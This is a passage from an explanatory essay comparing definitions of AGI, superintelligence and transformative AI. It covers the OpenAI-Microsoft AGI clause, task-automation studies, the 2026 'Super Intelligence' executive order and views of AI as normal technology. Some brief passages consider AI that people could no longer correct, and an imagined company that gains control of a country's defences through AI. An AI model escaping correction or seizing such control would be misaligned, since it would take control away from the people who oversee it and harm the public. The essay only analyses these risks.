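Microsoft's exclusive rights would also last only until AGI. The announcement did not name the panel's members or state the definition they would apply. In a joint statement in February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said the contractual definition and the process were unchanged, but again did not state the definition.

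On 27 April, Microsoft (2026) announced new terms under which OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison and The Decoder conclude that the AGI clause is gone. *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026), from the Brazilian business magazine Exame, adds that there is no longer a panel or any formal duty to announce AGI. That is a reasonable inference, but Microsoft's announcement does not mention AGI or the panel. *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reported another revision in July, though the April terms had already ended Microsoft's exclusivity.

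Two imaginary machines show how much the versions differ. The first outperforms people at most paid work, but rivals sell equally good systems at cost, so nobody can make much profit. The second only chooses which advertisements to show, but could earn its investors $100 billion.

| Terms | General worker without profits | Profitable advertising program |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 contract | AGI | Not AGI |
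| Profit condition alone, as in the popular summary | Not AGI | AGI |
| Both conditions, as The Decoder reports them | Not AGI | Not AGI |
| October 2025 | AGI if OpenAI declares it and the panel agrees | AGI if OpenAI declares it and the panel agrees |
| April 2026 | No effect on payments or licence | No effect on payments or licence |

Profit is a poor test of ability because it depends on competitors. The general worker would have met both reported conditions if OpenAI had been the only company able to build it. A panel could have judged more sensibly, but only by answering the questions about "most", "outperform" and "valuable" that the Charter leaves open. The two companies had billions of dollars at stake, so it is not surprising that they ended up with calendar dates instead.

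### Measuring machines on paid work

Researchers have an easier job than the panel would have had, because they can report how much work machines do at several standards and let readers choose one. The broadest attempt so far is *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from the MIT FutureTech research group. The team started with O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the tasks in each occupation, and used GPT-4 to pick out tasks on which a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time. They then collected up to two realistic examples of each task, for a total of 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks. Five models from a pool of 41 attempted each example.

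People with experience of the work gave the answers more than 60,000 ratings from 1 to 9, based on how a manager would probably judge them. A 7 means the answer is just good enough to use without editing, an 8 means it is as good as an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better.

| Standard, with no human editing | Success across all 41 models | Projection for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| At least just good enough | 60% | 88–97% |
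| At least as good as an average worker | 49.7% | 85–96% |
| Better than an average worker | 27% | 78–91% |

The middle column shows why "outperform" matters. The models produce usable work on most of these examples, but they at least match an average worker on just under half and do better than one, as the Charter's wording suggests they must, on barely a quarter. These figures are averages over old and new, large and small models, so they do not describe any one system. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the share of leading models' work that was usable rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

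The projection assumes that this pace continues. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. A failure rate of 30% in late 2025 would then fall to 7.5% sometime between early 2030 and mid-2031. They call the projection an upper bound because progress could slow as computing power becomes harder to scale up or improvements in hardware and algorithms become scarcer.

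The study's title refers to two ways automation might arrive. In a "crashing wave", models go quickly from failing nearly all tasks of a certain length to completing nearly all of them. In a "rising tide", they improve gradually on short and long tasks together. The results look much more like a rising tide, because the success rate falls by only about 6.6 percentage points from the 60% average when a task takes a person ten times as long.

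If AI improves gradually across many tasks, it is hard to date AGI by when AI can do "most" work, because nothing distinctive happens when the share passes one half. At the estimated pace, success rates would take five to six and a half years to rise from 50% to 90%. "Most" could mean either level, so two forecasters could agree on every measurement in the study and still give dates several years apart.

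The "88–97% by 2030" figure is also not a share of the economy, because GPT-4 had already removed the tasks for which language models looked least useful, and the study leaves out purely physical activities. Among job families, installation, maintenance and repair had the highest average success, at 69%, and legal work had the lowest, at 49.8%. The 69% covers only the parts of repair work that a model can handle in text, so the comparison doesn't show that models are better at repair work as a whole than at legal work.

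An average success rate also does not show how much work an employer could hand over. A rate of 60% could mean that models always succeed at six tasks in ten, which the employer can then delegate, or that they succeed six times in ten at every task, in which case someone has to check everything.

GDPval, the OpenAI test that Mertens and colleagues consider closest to their own study, compares models' work with finished work by people in 44 US occupations. Professionals judge the two side by side without knowing which is which. In the results OpenAI published in September 2025, the judges rated the best model's work as good as the human's or better in just under half of the comparisons. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released a month later, tests AI agents on entire freelance projects in fields such as animation, architecture and game development. The best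 agent produced work that a client would accept on only 2.5% of the projects.

The first GDPval and Remote Labor Index results are a year old, too old to judge the models of 2026. The gap between them is still informative because both came from the same generation of AI systems. GDPval gives a model a well-specified piece of work, while the Remote Labor Index requires everything the client ordered, often in several media and file formats. The gap is probably due partly to the choice of projects and partly to how much work each task includes.

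### Tasks are not jobs

Besides completing individual tasks, a worker notices what needs doing, decides what can wait, asks a colleague about an odd instruction and takes responsibility for the result. When researchers test a model by giving it one written task at a time, they have already done much of this other work for it.

Errors also accumulate. Imagine a job in which twenty tasks have to go right each week, nobody checks the work, and each task succeeds or fails independently. If a machine succeeds at each task 88% of the time, the low end of the projection for 2030, it gets through about 8% of weeks without an error. At 97%, the high end, it gets through about 54%. So even if the projection comes true, machines might still be unable to hold most jobs unsupervised.

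Those figures are too pessimistic for many real jobs. People make mistakes too, and offices have reviews and second signatures to catch them. A machine can often check its work or try again. Employers can also rearrange the work. If software reliably does 70% of the tasks of a ten-person team, and each task takes about the same time, three people can do the rest. Someone worried about employment is therefore right to watch tasks, because the other seven may lose their jobs without any machine having done a whole job.

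But a high score on separate tasks is poor evidence that a system is highly autonomous, as the Charter's definition requires. Better evidence would come from a trial in which a system does an entire job for months, with as much supervision as a new employee would get. *Beyond the Turing Test* asks whether AI can "hold down a job". Nilsson's test already used jobs as its unit, so this objection applies more to the usual ways of measuring work than to defining AGI by work.

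### What happens when valuable work changes

The other common objection is that machines change the work we measure them against. When software takes over a task, the task becomes cheap and people move to work that still needs them. For example, after spreadsheets took over the arithmetic in ledgers, accountants went on to sell advice about the numbers. If "economically valuable work" means whatever people are paid for at the time, people might always seem to do most of it, however capable machines become.

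Fixing the list of work in advance solves part of the problem. A machine that could do most of the paid work of 2025 would qualify even if nobody still did that work for a living. The Forecasting Research Institute does something similar when it uses the performance of professionals in 2025 as its standard. But the date when a machine qualifies may then mean less. By 2040, a system could pass on the old list but be unable to do the jobs people were paid for, if those jobs did not exist in 2025.

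A definition can allow for changes in work by also requiring the system to learn new jobs about as quickly and cheaply as people do. If it can, moving into new kinds of work won't protect people for long, because the machine can learn that work too. This requirement brings back the ability to learn, which Chollet puts at the centre of intelligence. A definition based on work therefore needs at least one claim about the machine's mental abilities once the work changes, though it can ignore how the machine thinks while the work stays the same.

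Some work might also stay out of reach because part of what people value is that a person does it. People still pay to watch chess grandmasters play each other, though programs have long beaten every human player. The same may be true of live music, or of a priest's visit to a dying man. "Outperform" has no clear meaning for such work. If it remains a small part of the economy, machines could still do most of the rest and satisfy the Charter. If people spend much more on it as machines make other things cheap, most valuable work, measured by current wages, could stay human even after machines had surpassed people at everything else.

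## Superintelligence as the endpoint

Human abilities and human jobs are convenient standards, but neither limits what machines can do. Many researchers therefore regard AGI as a stage AI will pass through, and think forecasters should be predicting when superintelligence will arrive.

### Why progress need not stop at the human level

A brain has to fit inside a skull, run on about 20 watts and send signals along nerve fibres at no more than about 120 metres a second. Computers don't have these limits, and a developer who wants a larger or faster machine can add chips. Keep the Future Human lists other advantages that a human-level machine would have from the start. It would not tire, its owner could copy it along with everything it had learned, and the copies could pool what they learned separately. A hospital with one excellent AI diagnostician, for example, could run as many copies as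 it could afford.

Games provide the clearest evidence that the human level is not a ceiling for machines. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which learned partly from human games, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A year later AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself, won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee. But every game of Go has a definite winner, so a program can keep finding out which moves work. A system that learns law or nursing mainly by imitating people has less to learn from them once it imitates them well. Progress in such fields could slow near the human level until developers find another way to score the work, so machines may take much longer to pass people in some fields than in others.

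The stakes are also higher above the human level. People can check the work of a machine that is only as capable as they are, and they already have police, auditors and courts to deal with capable humans who misbehave. They might be unable to correct a machine that was far better than anyone at planning, persuasion and breaking into computers. The benefits could also be larger, since such a machine might find treatments that human researchers would never discover. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) treat human-level AI as the start of a chain of events that leads fairly rapidly to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. How fast this would happen is a separate dispute.

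### How far above human?

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often dated 1965), the British mathematician Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

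I. J. Good's "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. James Barrat reports in *Our Final Invention* (2013) that Good, late in life, suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction".

If the human level is an arbitrary endpoint, higher levels may be arbitrary too. Good's "last invention" is a partial exception, because the point at which human inventors stop being useful matters however intelligence is measured. But the intelligence explosion he described doesn't require an ultraintelligent machine. A machine that was better than people at designing machines could start one, even if it was bad at other things, such as poetry. Someone who mainly fears or hopes for an explosion should therefore forecast that narrower ability, which could arrive sooner.

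The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), defines the term as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. He distinguishes three forms:

- A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance, across many general fields, is vastly better than that of any existing system.
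- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as people are smarter than chimpanzees. More chimpanzees, or faster ones, would not produce a proof in algebra.

Bostrom argues that any of the three forms of superintelligence (speed, collective and quality) could in time create the other two. They may still arrive years apart, and a company could build the first two by buying more hardware for a system it already had.

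"Greatly" leaves open how large the lead must be. In the DeepMind grid described earlier, Morris and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring the top level of AI to outperform all humans, by any margin. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI that leads the best humans by twice as much as the best humans lead the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

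Chess ratings make this standard easy to apply. A typical grandmaster, taken here as the median professional, is rated about 2500, and the best human player about 2840. The gap is 340 points, so a superintelligent chess player would need a lead of twice that, 680 points, and a rating of about 3520. The strongest programs are rated around 3600, so they roughly meet the standard in chess, although their ratings come from games against other programs and are not strictly comparable.

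Most work has no such ratings, so anyone applying the definition must choose a scale on which to double the gap. Suppose the median programmer finishes one project a month and the best programmer finishes five. Measured as a difference, the gap is four projects, so an ASI must lead the best programmer by eight and finish 13 a month. Measured as a ratio, the gap is five to one, and doubling it on a logarithmic scale means an ASI must be 25 times as fast as the best programmer and finish 125 projects a month.

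The best-known political use of the term is the Statement on Superintelligence, released in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that this will be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, more than 50,000 people signed it, including five Nobel laureates. The sentence calling for the ban doesn't define superintelligence, but the introduction describes companies' goal as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A signatory explaining the Statement in Asia Times used almost the same description. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) uses "vastly more capable than humans" instead.

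A law banning superintelligence would have to specify whether a system must outperform all humans "significantly" or "vastly", a difference that a campaign can leave unresolved. It would also need a test that regulators could apply before a company had built the forbidden system. Nobody can compare an untrained model with all humans, so an enforceable ban would probably have to use a substitute, such as the amount of computing power used in training.

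### A million engineers and one polymath

Two imaginary systems show how much these definitions differ. One is a million copies of a competent engineer, each running at 50 times human speed. A copy that works day and night does as much in a year as 219 engineers who each work 2,000 hours, so the million copies do the work of about 219 million engineers. But each copy has only a competent engineer's judgment, and they all share the same blind spots. The other, the polymath, is a single machine that thinks at human speed and is slightly better than the best living person in every field.

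| Definition | A million fast engineers | The polymath |
|---|---|---|
| Good | No, since the cleverest people still have better ideas | No, since it does not "far surpass" them |
| Bostrom | Yes, as a collective, if they cooperate well and can learn other fields | No, since its lead is small |
| Morris and colleagues, top level | No | Yes |
| AI Futures Project | No | No |
| Statement on Superintelligence | No | Probably not |
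| Keep the Future Human | Perhaps, on speed alone | No, though it is a "full" AGI |

The "no" answers for the engineers depend on judging them by the quality of their best work. If speed counts and the million engineers are treated as one system, they would beat any single person at most tasks with a deadline. They could design and check a new power station in less time than a human expert would take to read the brief, though they might still never think of general relativity.

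The million engineers would threaten a rival engineering firm more than the polymath would, although most of the definitions exclude the engineers. In economic and military competition, quantity and speed may matter well before any machine has better ideas than the best people.

### Strict AGI and Amodei's "powerful AI"

AGI, on a strict definition, is already superhuman, because nobody is an expert in every field. Keep the Future Human therefore treats "full" AGI as another name for superhuman general-purpose AI. It suggests imagining the ten most knowledgeable and competent people you know of as a single mind that speaks 100 languages and works for less than the minimum wage.

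A system with that breadth could do things no person can, even if it didn't surpass any specialist in their own field. A heart specialist who needs an unfamiliar statistical method has to find a statistician, and each has to explain their subject to the other. A machine expert in both could start at once. It might also see a connection that both people would miss because each knows only one of the fields.

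On this strict reading, a forecaster who predicts when AGI will arrive is predicting the arrival of something close to a weak superintelligence. A stronger superintelligence would differ mostly in how far it surpasses humans, how fast it runs and how many systems it includes. *Keep the Future Human* describes a bare minimum for superintelligence: many AGIs, each much more capable than the top human expert, that run at 100 times human speed and coordinate extremely well.

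Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, describes a system between AGI and superintelligence in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He finds the term "AGI" imprecise and overhyped, so he uses "powerful AI" instead. This AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, programming and writing. It can do anything a person can do remotely through a computer, including running laboratory equipment, and it can work on a task alone for days or weeks. Its developer can run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

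Each genius in Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might be only slightly better than the best people, which would make it an AGI on a strict definition. The whole country fits Bostrom's speed and collective forms of superintelligence and comes close to the minimum in Keep the Future Human, but it need not meet the AI Futures Project's standard. Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, or take much longer. Calling this a forecast of AGI leaves out the millions of fast copies, while calling it a forecast of superintelligence may imply a lead over the best humans that he did not claim.

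The number of copies also depends on how much hardware each one needs. Amodei reasons that the hardware used to train the system could run millions of copies. If a single copy needed a whole data centre, its owner would have one genius instead of a country of them, and the gap between AGI and superintelligence would be much wider.

### "Super intelligence" in official documents

In September 2026 the term acquired a much weaker meaning in Washington. President Trump was using it for AI in general, and *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) described this as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art. About a week later, on September 29, Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". He told his guests that "the word super is the best word of all", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants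 sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The order gives "Super Intelligence" the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in US law, according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. That meaning is broad enough to include a spam filter. It covers machine-based systems that can, for objectives set by people, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*.

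The president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the order doesn't specify whether the proposal will be public and that only Congress can change the statute. The new definition must reflect the capabilities described in the order's opening section, such as amplifying human ingenuity and unlocking new forms of creativity. That section doesn't compare machine performance with human performance, so even a definition that followed it closely could include systems far below expert level.

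On the day of the order, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies committed to internal controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor and a supervising board committee. Neither IANS's long extracts nor Arnold & Porter's analysis includes a definition of super intelligence. The commitments can work without one, because they apply to companies that train and deploy "frontier models". *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026) reports that the companies have promised to set up the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026, whether or not a machine outperforms humanity by then.

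The term is equally loose in the talks between the United States and China. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but China's statement refers to the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The published accounts give no threshold of ability for superintelligence, and the agenda concerns systems that already exist. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that, before the November meeting in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent listed its aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing ways to test advanced models, keeping human judgment in control and opening a direct channel for serious incidents.

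Both meanings can now appear in one news story. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* uses "SI" for the AI that armies already have. It then quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, on superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field", and Representative Yassamin Ansari, who wants to ban artificial superintelligence. The order's present definition is so broad that a ban based on it would outlaw spam filters.

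The confusion may spread to companies. In late November Trump said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, would soon make the term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) adds that neither the White House nor the regulator immediately gave details, and that a binding rule could face a free-speech challenge. If the rule survived, a firm could report its income from a customer-service chatbot as income from "super intelligence". A date for "super intelligence" in a federal document or a company filing may therefore have nothing to do with a machine that surpasses people.

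### Is there a single scale of intelligence?

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of Wired, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning because intelligence has many dimensions. Many people who worry about superintelligence agree that it has many dimensions. *Keep the Future Human*, for example, calls intelligence "very multi-dimensional" and predicts that machines will be far ahead of people in some respects and behind in others.

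Most definitions of superintelligence can do without a single scale of intelligence because they compare performance task by task. A machine that beats the best person at every task is ahead overall, however the tasks are weighted.

The objection is stronger against superintelligence as a date to watch. When a definition covers virtually all tasks, a few persistent weaknesses can postpone the date for years. A machine that was far better than anyone at biology, hacking and persuasion but could not run a long project without losing track of it would not qualify. Yet it could already do much of the good and harm that made people care about superintelligence. A health ministry or a cybersecurity agency would do better to forecast the abilities it is concerned with.

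People who fear losing control of AI have a stronger reason to watch the broad endpoint, because as long as a machine has an important weakness, people may be able to use it to stop the machine. Only some weaknesses would help, however, since being bad at writing novels, for example, would not make a machine easier to switch off.

### What more intelligence can achieve

A machine far smarter than any scientist could still have to wait for cells to grow. Amodei argues in *Machines of Loving Grace* that intelligence can be limited by the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, laws and other human constraints, and the laws of physics.

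Suppose a research project spends 60% of its time on thinking and 40% on waiting for experiments. If a machine does the thinking 100 times faster, the thinking shrinks to 0.6% of the original time, but the waiting still takes 40%. The project runs about two and a half times as fast, and even infinitely fast thinking would not noticeably improve on that.

The usual reply is that a more intelligent researcher could reduce the waiting by choosing more informative experiments, running more of them at once, replacing some with simulations and inventing better instruments. Amodei estimates that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, a tenfold acceleration. To reach that in the example, the machine would have to cut the waiting by about three-quarters as well as think 100 times faster.

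That seems possible for laboratory work that can run in parallel. It is harder for a trial that measures five-year survival, although doctors sometimes accept an earlier sign, such as a shrinking tumour, as a substitute. Money and materials would also limit how many experiments could run at once, at least until the machine found cheaper ways to do them.

Mathematics and much of software depend far less on the outside world, so a superintelligence could transform them quickly. It could settle most open problems in number theory in its first year, while life expectancy might not change in that time.

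## AI built into the whole economy and society as the endpoint

A superintelligence could run for years on one company's servers without changing anyone's working day. People who care mainly about what AI does for hospitals, schools and factories therefore often choose AI built into the whole economy and society as their endpoint. They regard a laboratory demonstration as an early step, with most of the work still ahead.

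Ordinary usage supports defining fully developed AI as AI built into the whole economy and society. In the first century Hero of Alexandria described a toy spun by steam, yet nobody says the Romans had fully developed steam power. They had no engine that could pump out a mine and no trade of engineers to build and repair one.

There are also practical reasons to call a technology fully developed only once it is in use. Developers learn some things about a product only from its users. A program that warns nurses of failing kidneys may work well on old records but go off so often on a real ward that the nurses ignore it. Developers then have to change the program before it can help patients, so the laboratory version was unfinished even as a piece of engineering. Outsiders can also observe use more easily than intelligence. A health ministry can count the wards that rely on the program, while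 experts may argue for years over whether the model behind it is an AGI.

### Weiser's vanishing computers

The best-known version of this endpoint is older than today's AI. Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, wanted what he called ubiquitous computing. In *The Computer for the 21st Century*, an article for Scientific American, Weiser (1991) wrote that "the most profound technologies are those that disappear." His example was writing, which appears on street signs, billboards and sweet wrappers. People read a street sign to learn where they are without thinking of themselves as users of information technology.

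Weiser expected a single room to hold a hundred or more computers, from tags the size of a sticky note to screens the size of a blackboard. He pointed out that a computer can do useful things without artificial intelligence if it can detect which room it is in. A tool disappears when people have learned it so well that they stop noticing it, which can happen long after engineers have stopped improving it.

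By this standard, AI is fully developed only when a doctor thinks about using it as little as she now thinks about using electricity. Some older AI has already reached that point. Few people think about the spam filter when they open their email. Surveys are likely to miss much of this use, and to miss more as AI approaches Weiser's endpoint, because people tend not to report what they no longer notice.

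AI can also go unnoticed because it is hidden. A bank may turn people down for a loan without telling them that it used a credit-scoring program, and they may object strongly when they find out. Weiser had in mind tools that people stop noticing because they know them well, so hidden AI should not count as mature AI.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made a similar case for AI in their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They compare AI with electricity and expect it to have profound effects, a point they repeat in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). The essay's title misleads some readers into thinking that they expect little from AI. By "normal" they mean that AI will change society as other powerful general-purpose technologies have, through a long series of steps that people can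 influence.

Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, which he presented at a World Bank conference, divide the process into four stages. Invention produces methods, innovation turns them into applications, and diffusion consists of early adoption followed by adaptation:

| Stage | Narayanan's example | The same stage in a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | A model can read scans |
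| Applications | A code editor with AI | A program shows the radiologist each finding and the evidence for it |
| Early adoption | Individuals create simple apps with AI | A few radiologists learn when to trust the program |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | The hospital changes its shifts, insurers pay for machine readings and courts settle who is liable for mistakes |

Test scores mostly measure methods and are a poor guide to applications, because the tasks easiest to test are the least likely to resemble complex professional work, as Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains in its account of the essay. Better models also do little to speed up adaptation, which often requires many people to agree. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-20th-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising it are plain.

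They also distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can make a new model available to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but they may not use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the type of model automatically. This example partly undercuts the argument, since a single product change removed an obstacle that users had not overcome in a year, although most hospitals face obstacles that are harder to remove.

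In *AGI is not a milestone* (May 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor apply their reasoning to AGI. They contrast it with the atomic bomb, which was a real milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could doubt the explosion and the bomb changed world politics at once. They argue that AGI's arrival would not be obvious, because no particular level of ability marks it, and that its effects would not be immediate. In their view, businesses and governments have no reason to change their plans when a company declares it has built AGI, because the slow stages of diffusion are still to come.

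Narayanan and Kapoor argue that whether AI outperforms people at most valuable work, as OpenAI's Charter requires of AGI, depends on conditions in the world as well as on the AI's abilities. In their view, people should not and will not let an AI conduct large medical experiments on them as it sees fit, so no AI could do all of a medical researcher's job, however able it was. They therefore call it a "category error" to test a system alone in a laboratory and ask whether it outperforms people at their jobs.

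A defender of AGI as the endpoint can answer that the question is whether the machine could do the job if people allowed it to. Those who favour society-wide use as the endpoint reply that nobody can find out without putting the machine to work, since no simulation captures the mess of a real workplace, and so people can recognise AGI only in retrospect. That is a good reason to distrust announcements of AGI, but AGI could still have a date, because a machine could have an ability for years before anyone proved it.

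The September 2025 guide reduces the thesis to the claim that AI's benefits and harms arise when people deploy it, so that is the stage to influence. The thesis allows for rapid progress in the laboratory, so neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change whether people support it. This also makes the thesis hard to test. When asked what 2027 would look like, Narayanan and Kapoor said it would be much like 2025, and they decline to give scenarios for 2035 or 2045.

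They also do not claim that widespread use is the last stage. They compare themselves with someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted computers. Their argument therefore supports watching how people use AI, but it does not establish when AI would be fully developed.

Unreliability is one of the obstacles between a method and an application. In February the Berkman Klein Center (2026) announced a paper by Narayanan, Kapoor and others on evaluating AI agents, which suggests that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy because reliability has lagged behind. A program might read 95% of scans correctly but give two different answers when a radiologist submits the same scan twice, and a hospital would be unwise to let it work alone, whatever its average score.

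### Transformative AI

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed defining advanced AI by its consequences. He used the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a "transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". An AGI that changed little would not meet this definition. He wanted a term that could include systems without many human abilities, so a collection of narrow programs could qualify if it remade medicine, energy and war.

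The agricultural and industrial revolutions changed where most people lived and how they spent their days, so Karnofsky's standard is much higher than wide use. Other writers use the same label for less. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype*, a report from a European think tank, found meanings as weak as the smaller reorganisations of industry that AI has already caused. It adopts a middle position, "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power". It also describes a more specific proposal, in which transformation could come by any of three routes:

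- AI takes over the majority of full-time jobs worldwide, or work that earns more than half of all wages.
- AI independently makes discoveries or designs technologies that become the main cause of a new industrial revolution.
- AI irreversibly changes who holds power or how secure countries are, for example through mass surveillance or autonomous weapons.

One army's autonomous weapons could satisfy the last condition even if no office or home used AI. Transformative AI therefore doesn't have to be ubiquitous, although it would be if it met the job-based condition.

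Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wanted a definition she could use in a quantitative forecast. In a 2020 draft report, she reasoned that the growth of the world economy had sped up about tenfold during the Industrial Revolution. Another tenfold acceleration would raise growth from 2–3% a year to 20–30%. At 3% the world economy doubles in about 23 years, and at 25% it doubles in about three.

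But Cotra's definition requires only that the software would produce this acceleration if people used it everywhere it was profitable. A program with that potential would count as transformative on the day its developers finished it, even if the economy was still growing at 3% and most firms had never heard of it. Despite the word "transformative", she forecasts when software with this potential will exist. Anyone who compares her date with a forecast of AI's actual effects on growth has to add the years that firms would take to adopt the software.

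### China's AI Plus plan

Narayanan and Kapoor think the country that benefits most from AI will be the one that spreads it best, regardless of who builds AGI first. In 2025 they estimated that Chinese companies' models were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones in quality. They saw a larger gap between the two countries in digitisation, cloud computing use and worker training, all of which help AI spread.

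In August 2025 China's State Council, the central government's cabinet, published a plan for spreading it. The council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "AI Plus" Initiative* sets goals for three dates:

| By | Figure | Other goals |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Over 70% uptake of "new-generation intelligent terminals, intelligent agents and other applications" | Wide and deep integration of AI in six areas: science, industry, consumption, public well-being, governance and international cooperation |
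| 2030 | Over 90% uptake of the same things | An "intelligent economy" that is an important source of growth |
| 2035 | None | A new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society" |

The percentages measure uptake of a group of products, not shares of the economy or of the work that AI does. Intelligent terminals include AI phones and computers, connected cars, robots, smart-home equipment and wearable devices. The plan does not specify whether the 90% refers to people, households, firms or devices, or how often anyone must use a product for it to count.

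China's 2030 target doesn't specify what should be counted, and that choice greatly affects how hard the target is to meet. On one reading, China could meet it if nine in ten households owned a phone with an AI assistant, even if they asked it only about the weather. On another, nine in ten firms would need an AI agent that does real work for them, which would be much harder. Officials who have to report progress will have a reason to prefer the easier count.

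These are also targets, so they describe what a government intends, which may not match what it expects. Still, AI Plus is the clearest official example of treating integration as a goal with a deadline. None of its dated goals depends on a machine reaching human level, and the 2035 goal implies that there would be more to do even after 90% uptake. The remaining work is vague, since nobody could tell from the plan's wording alone whether a society had become "intelligent".

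### Breadth, depth and effect

A claim that AI is "everywhere" can refer to breadth, depth or effect. Breadth is the share of people, firms or public bodies that use AI at all. Depth is how much of their work depends on it. Effect is how much society differs from what it would have been without AI.

Many people can use AI without using it much. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, based on national surveys in the United States, found that 45% of people aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in late 2024, but that it assisted only 1–7% of all work hours. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that use in personal or working life had reached 62% by May 2026, but that only a quarter of those users used it every day. It is also harder to track how much people use AI than how many people use it. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT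 Moment* concludes that average use per person has probably been rising, but that it is unclear by how much.

What people use AI for matters as well as how much they use it. When the American Medical Association reported that a majority of doctors used AI, it included those who used it to transcribe dictated notes. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

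Hours of use are an imperfect measure of how deeply AI is built into a society. Asking what would happen if someone turned the AI off is often more informative. A surgical team might spend six hours a day with a program that types up notes and two minutes with one that matches patients to donated blood. The team could type its own notes if the first program failed, but it might have to cancel operations if the second did.

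AI's effect is the hardest to measure, because it requires a comparison with a world without AI. The economist Paul Krugman notes that radical new technologies did not drive the great productivity boom after the Second World War. Fast growth while AI was spreading would therefore not prove that AI caused it, although growth of 20% a year would leave little doubt.

Six imaginary cases show how the three measures can separate:

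| Case | Breadth | Depth | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every clinic uses AI to type up notes | High | Low | Low |
| Every law firm depends on AI, and so do its opponents | High | High | Low |
| Every voter asks the same chatbot one question, and its answer decides an election | High | Low | High |
| One drug company depends on AI for all its research and discovers nothing unusual | Low | High | Low |
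| One laboratory gets the design of a malaria cure from a single AI session | Low | Low | High |
| One AI company automates its research and gains control of a country's defences | Low | High | High |

If both sides in every lawsuit use AI to produce longer arguments and search more documents, neither can stop without putting itself at a disadvantage, but the courts may reach much the same decisions as before. Narayanan and Kapoor think competition in legal services and scientific research already turns some of AI's productivity gains into arms races like this, with little benefit to society.

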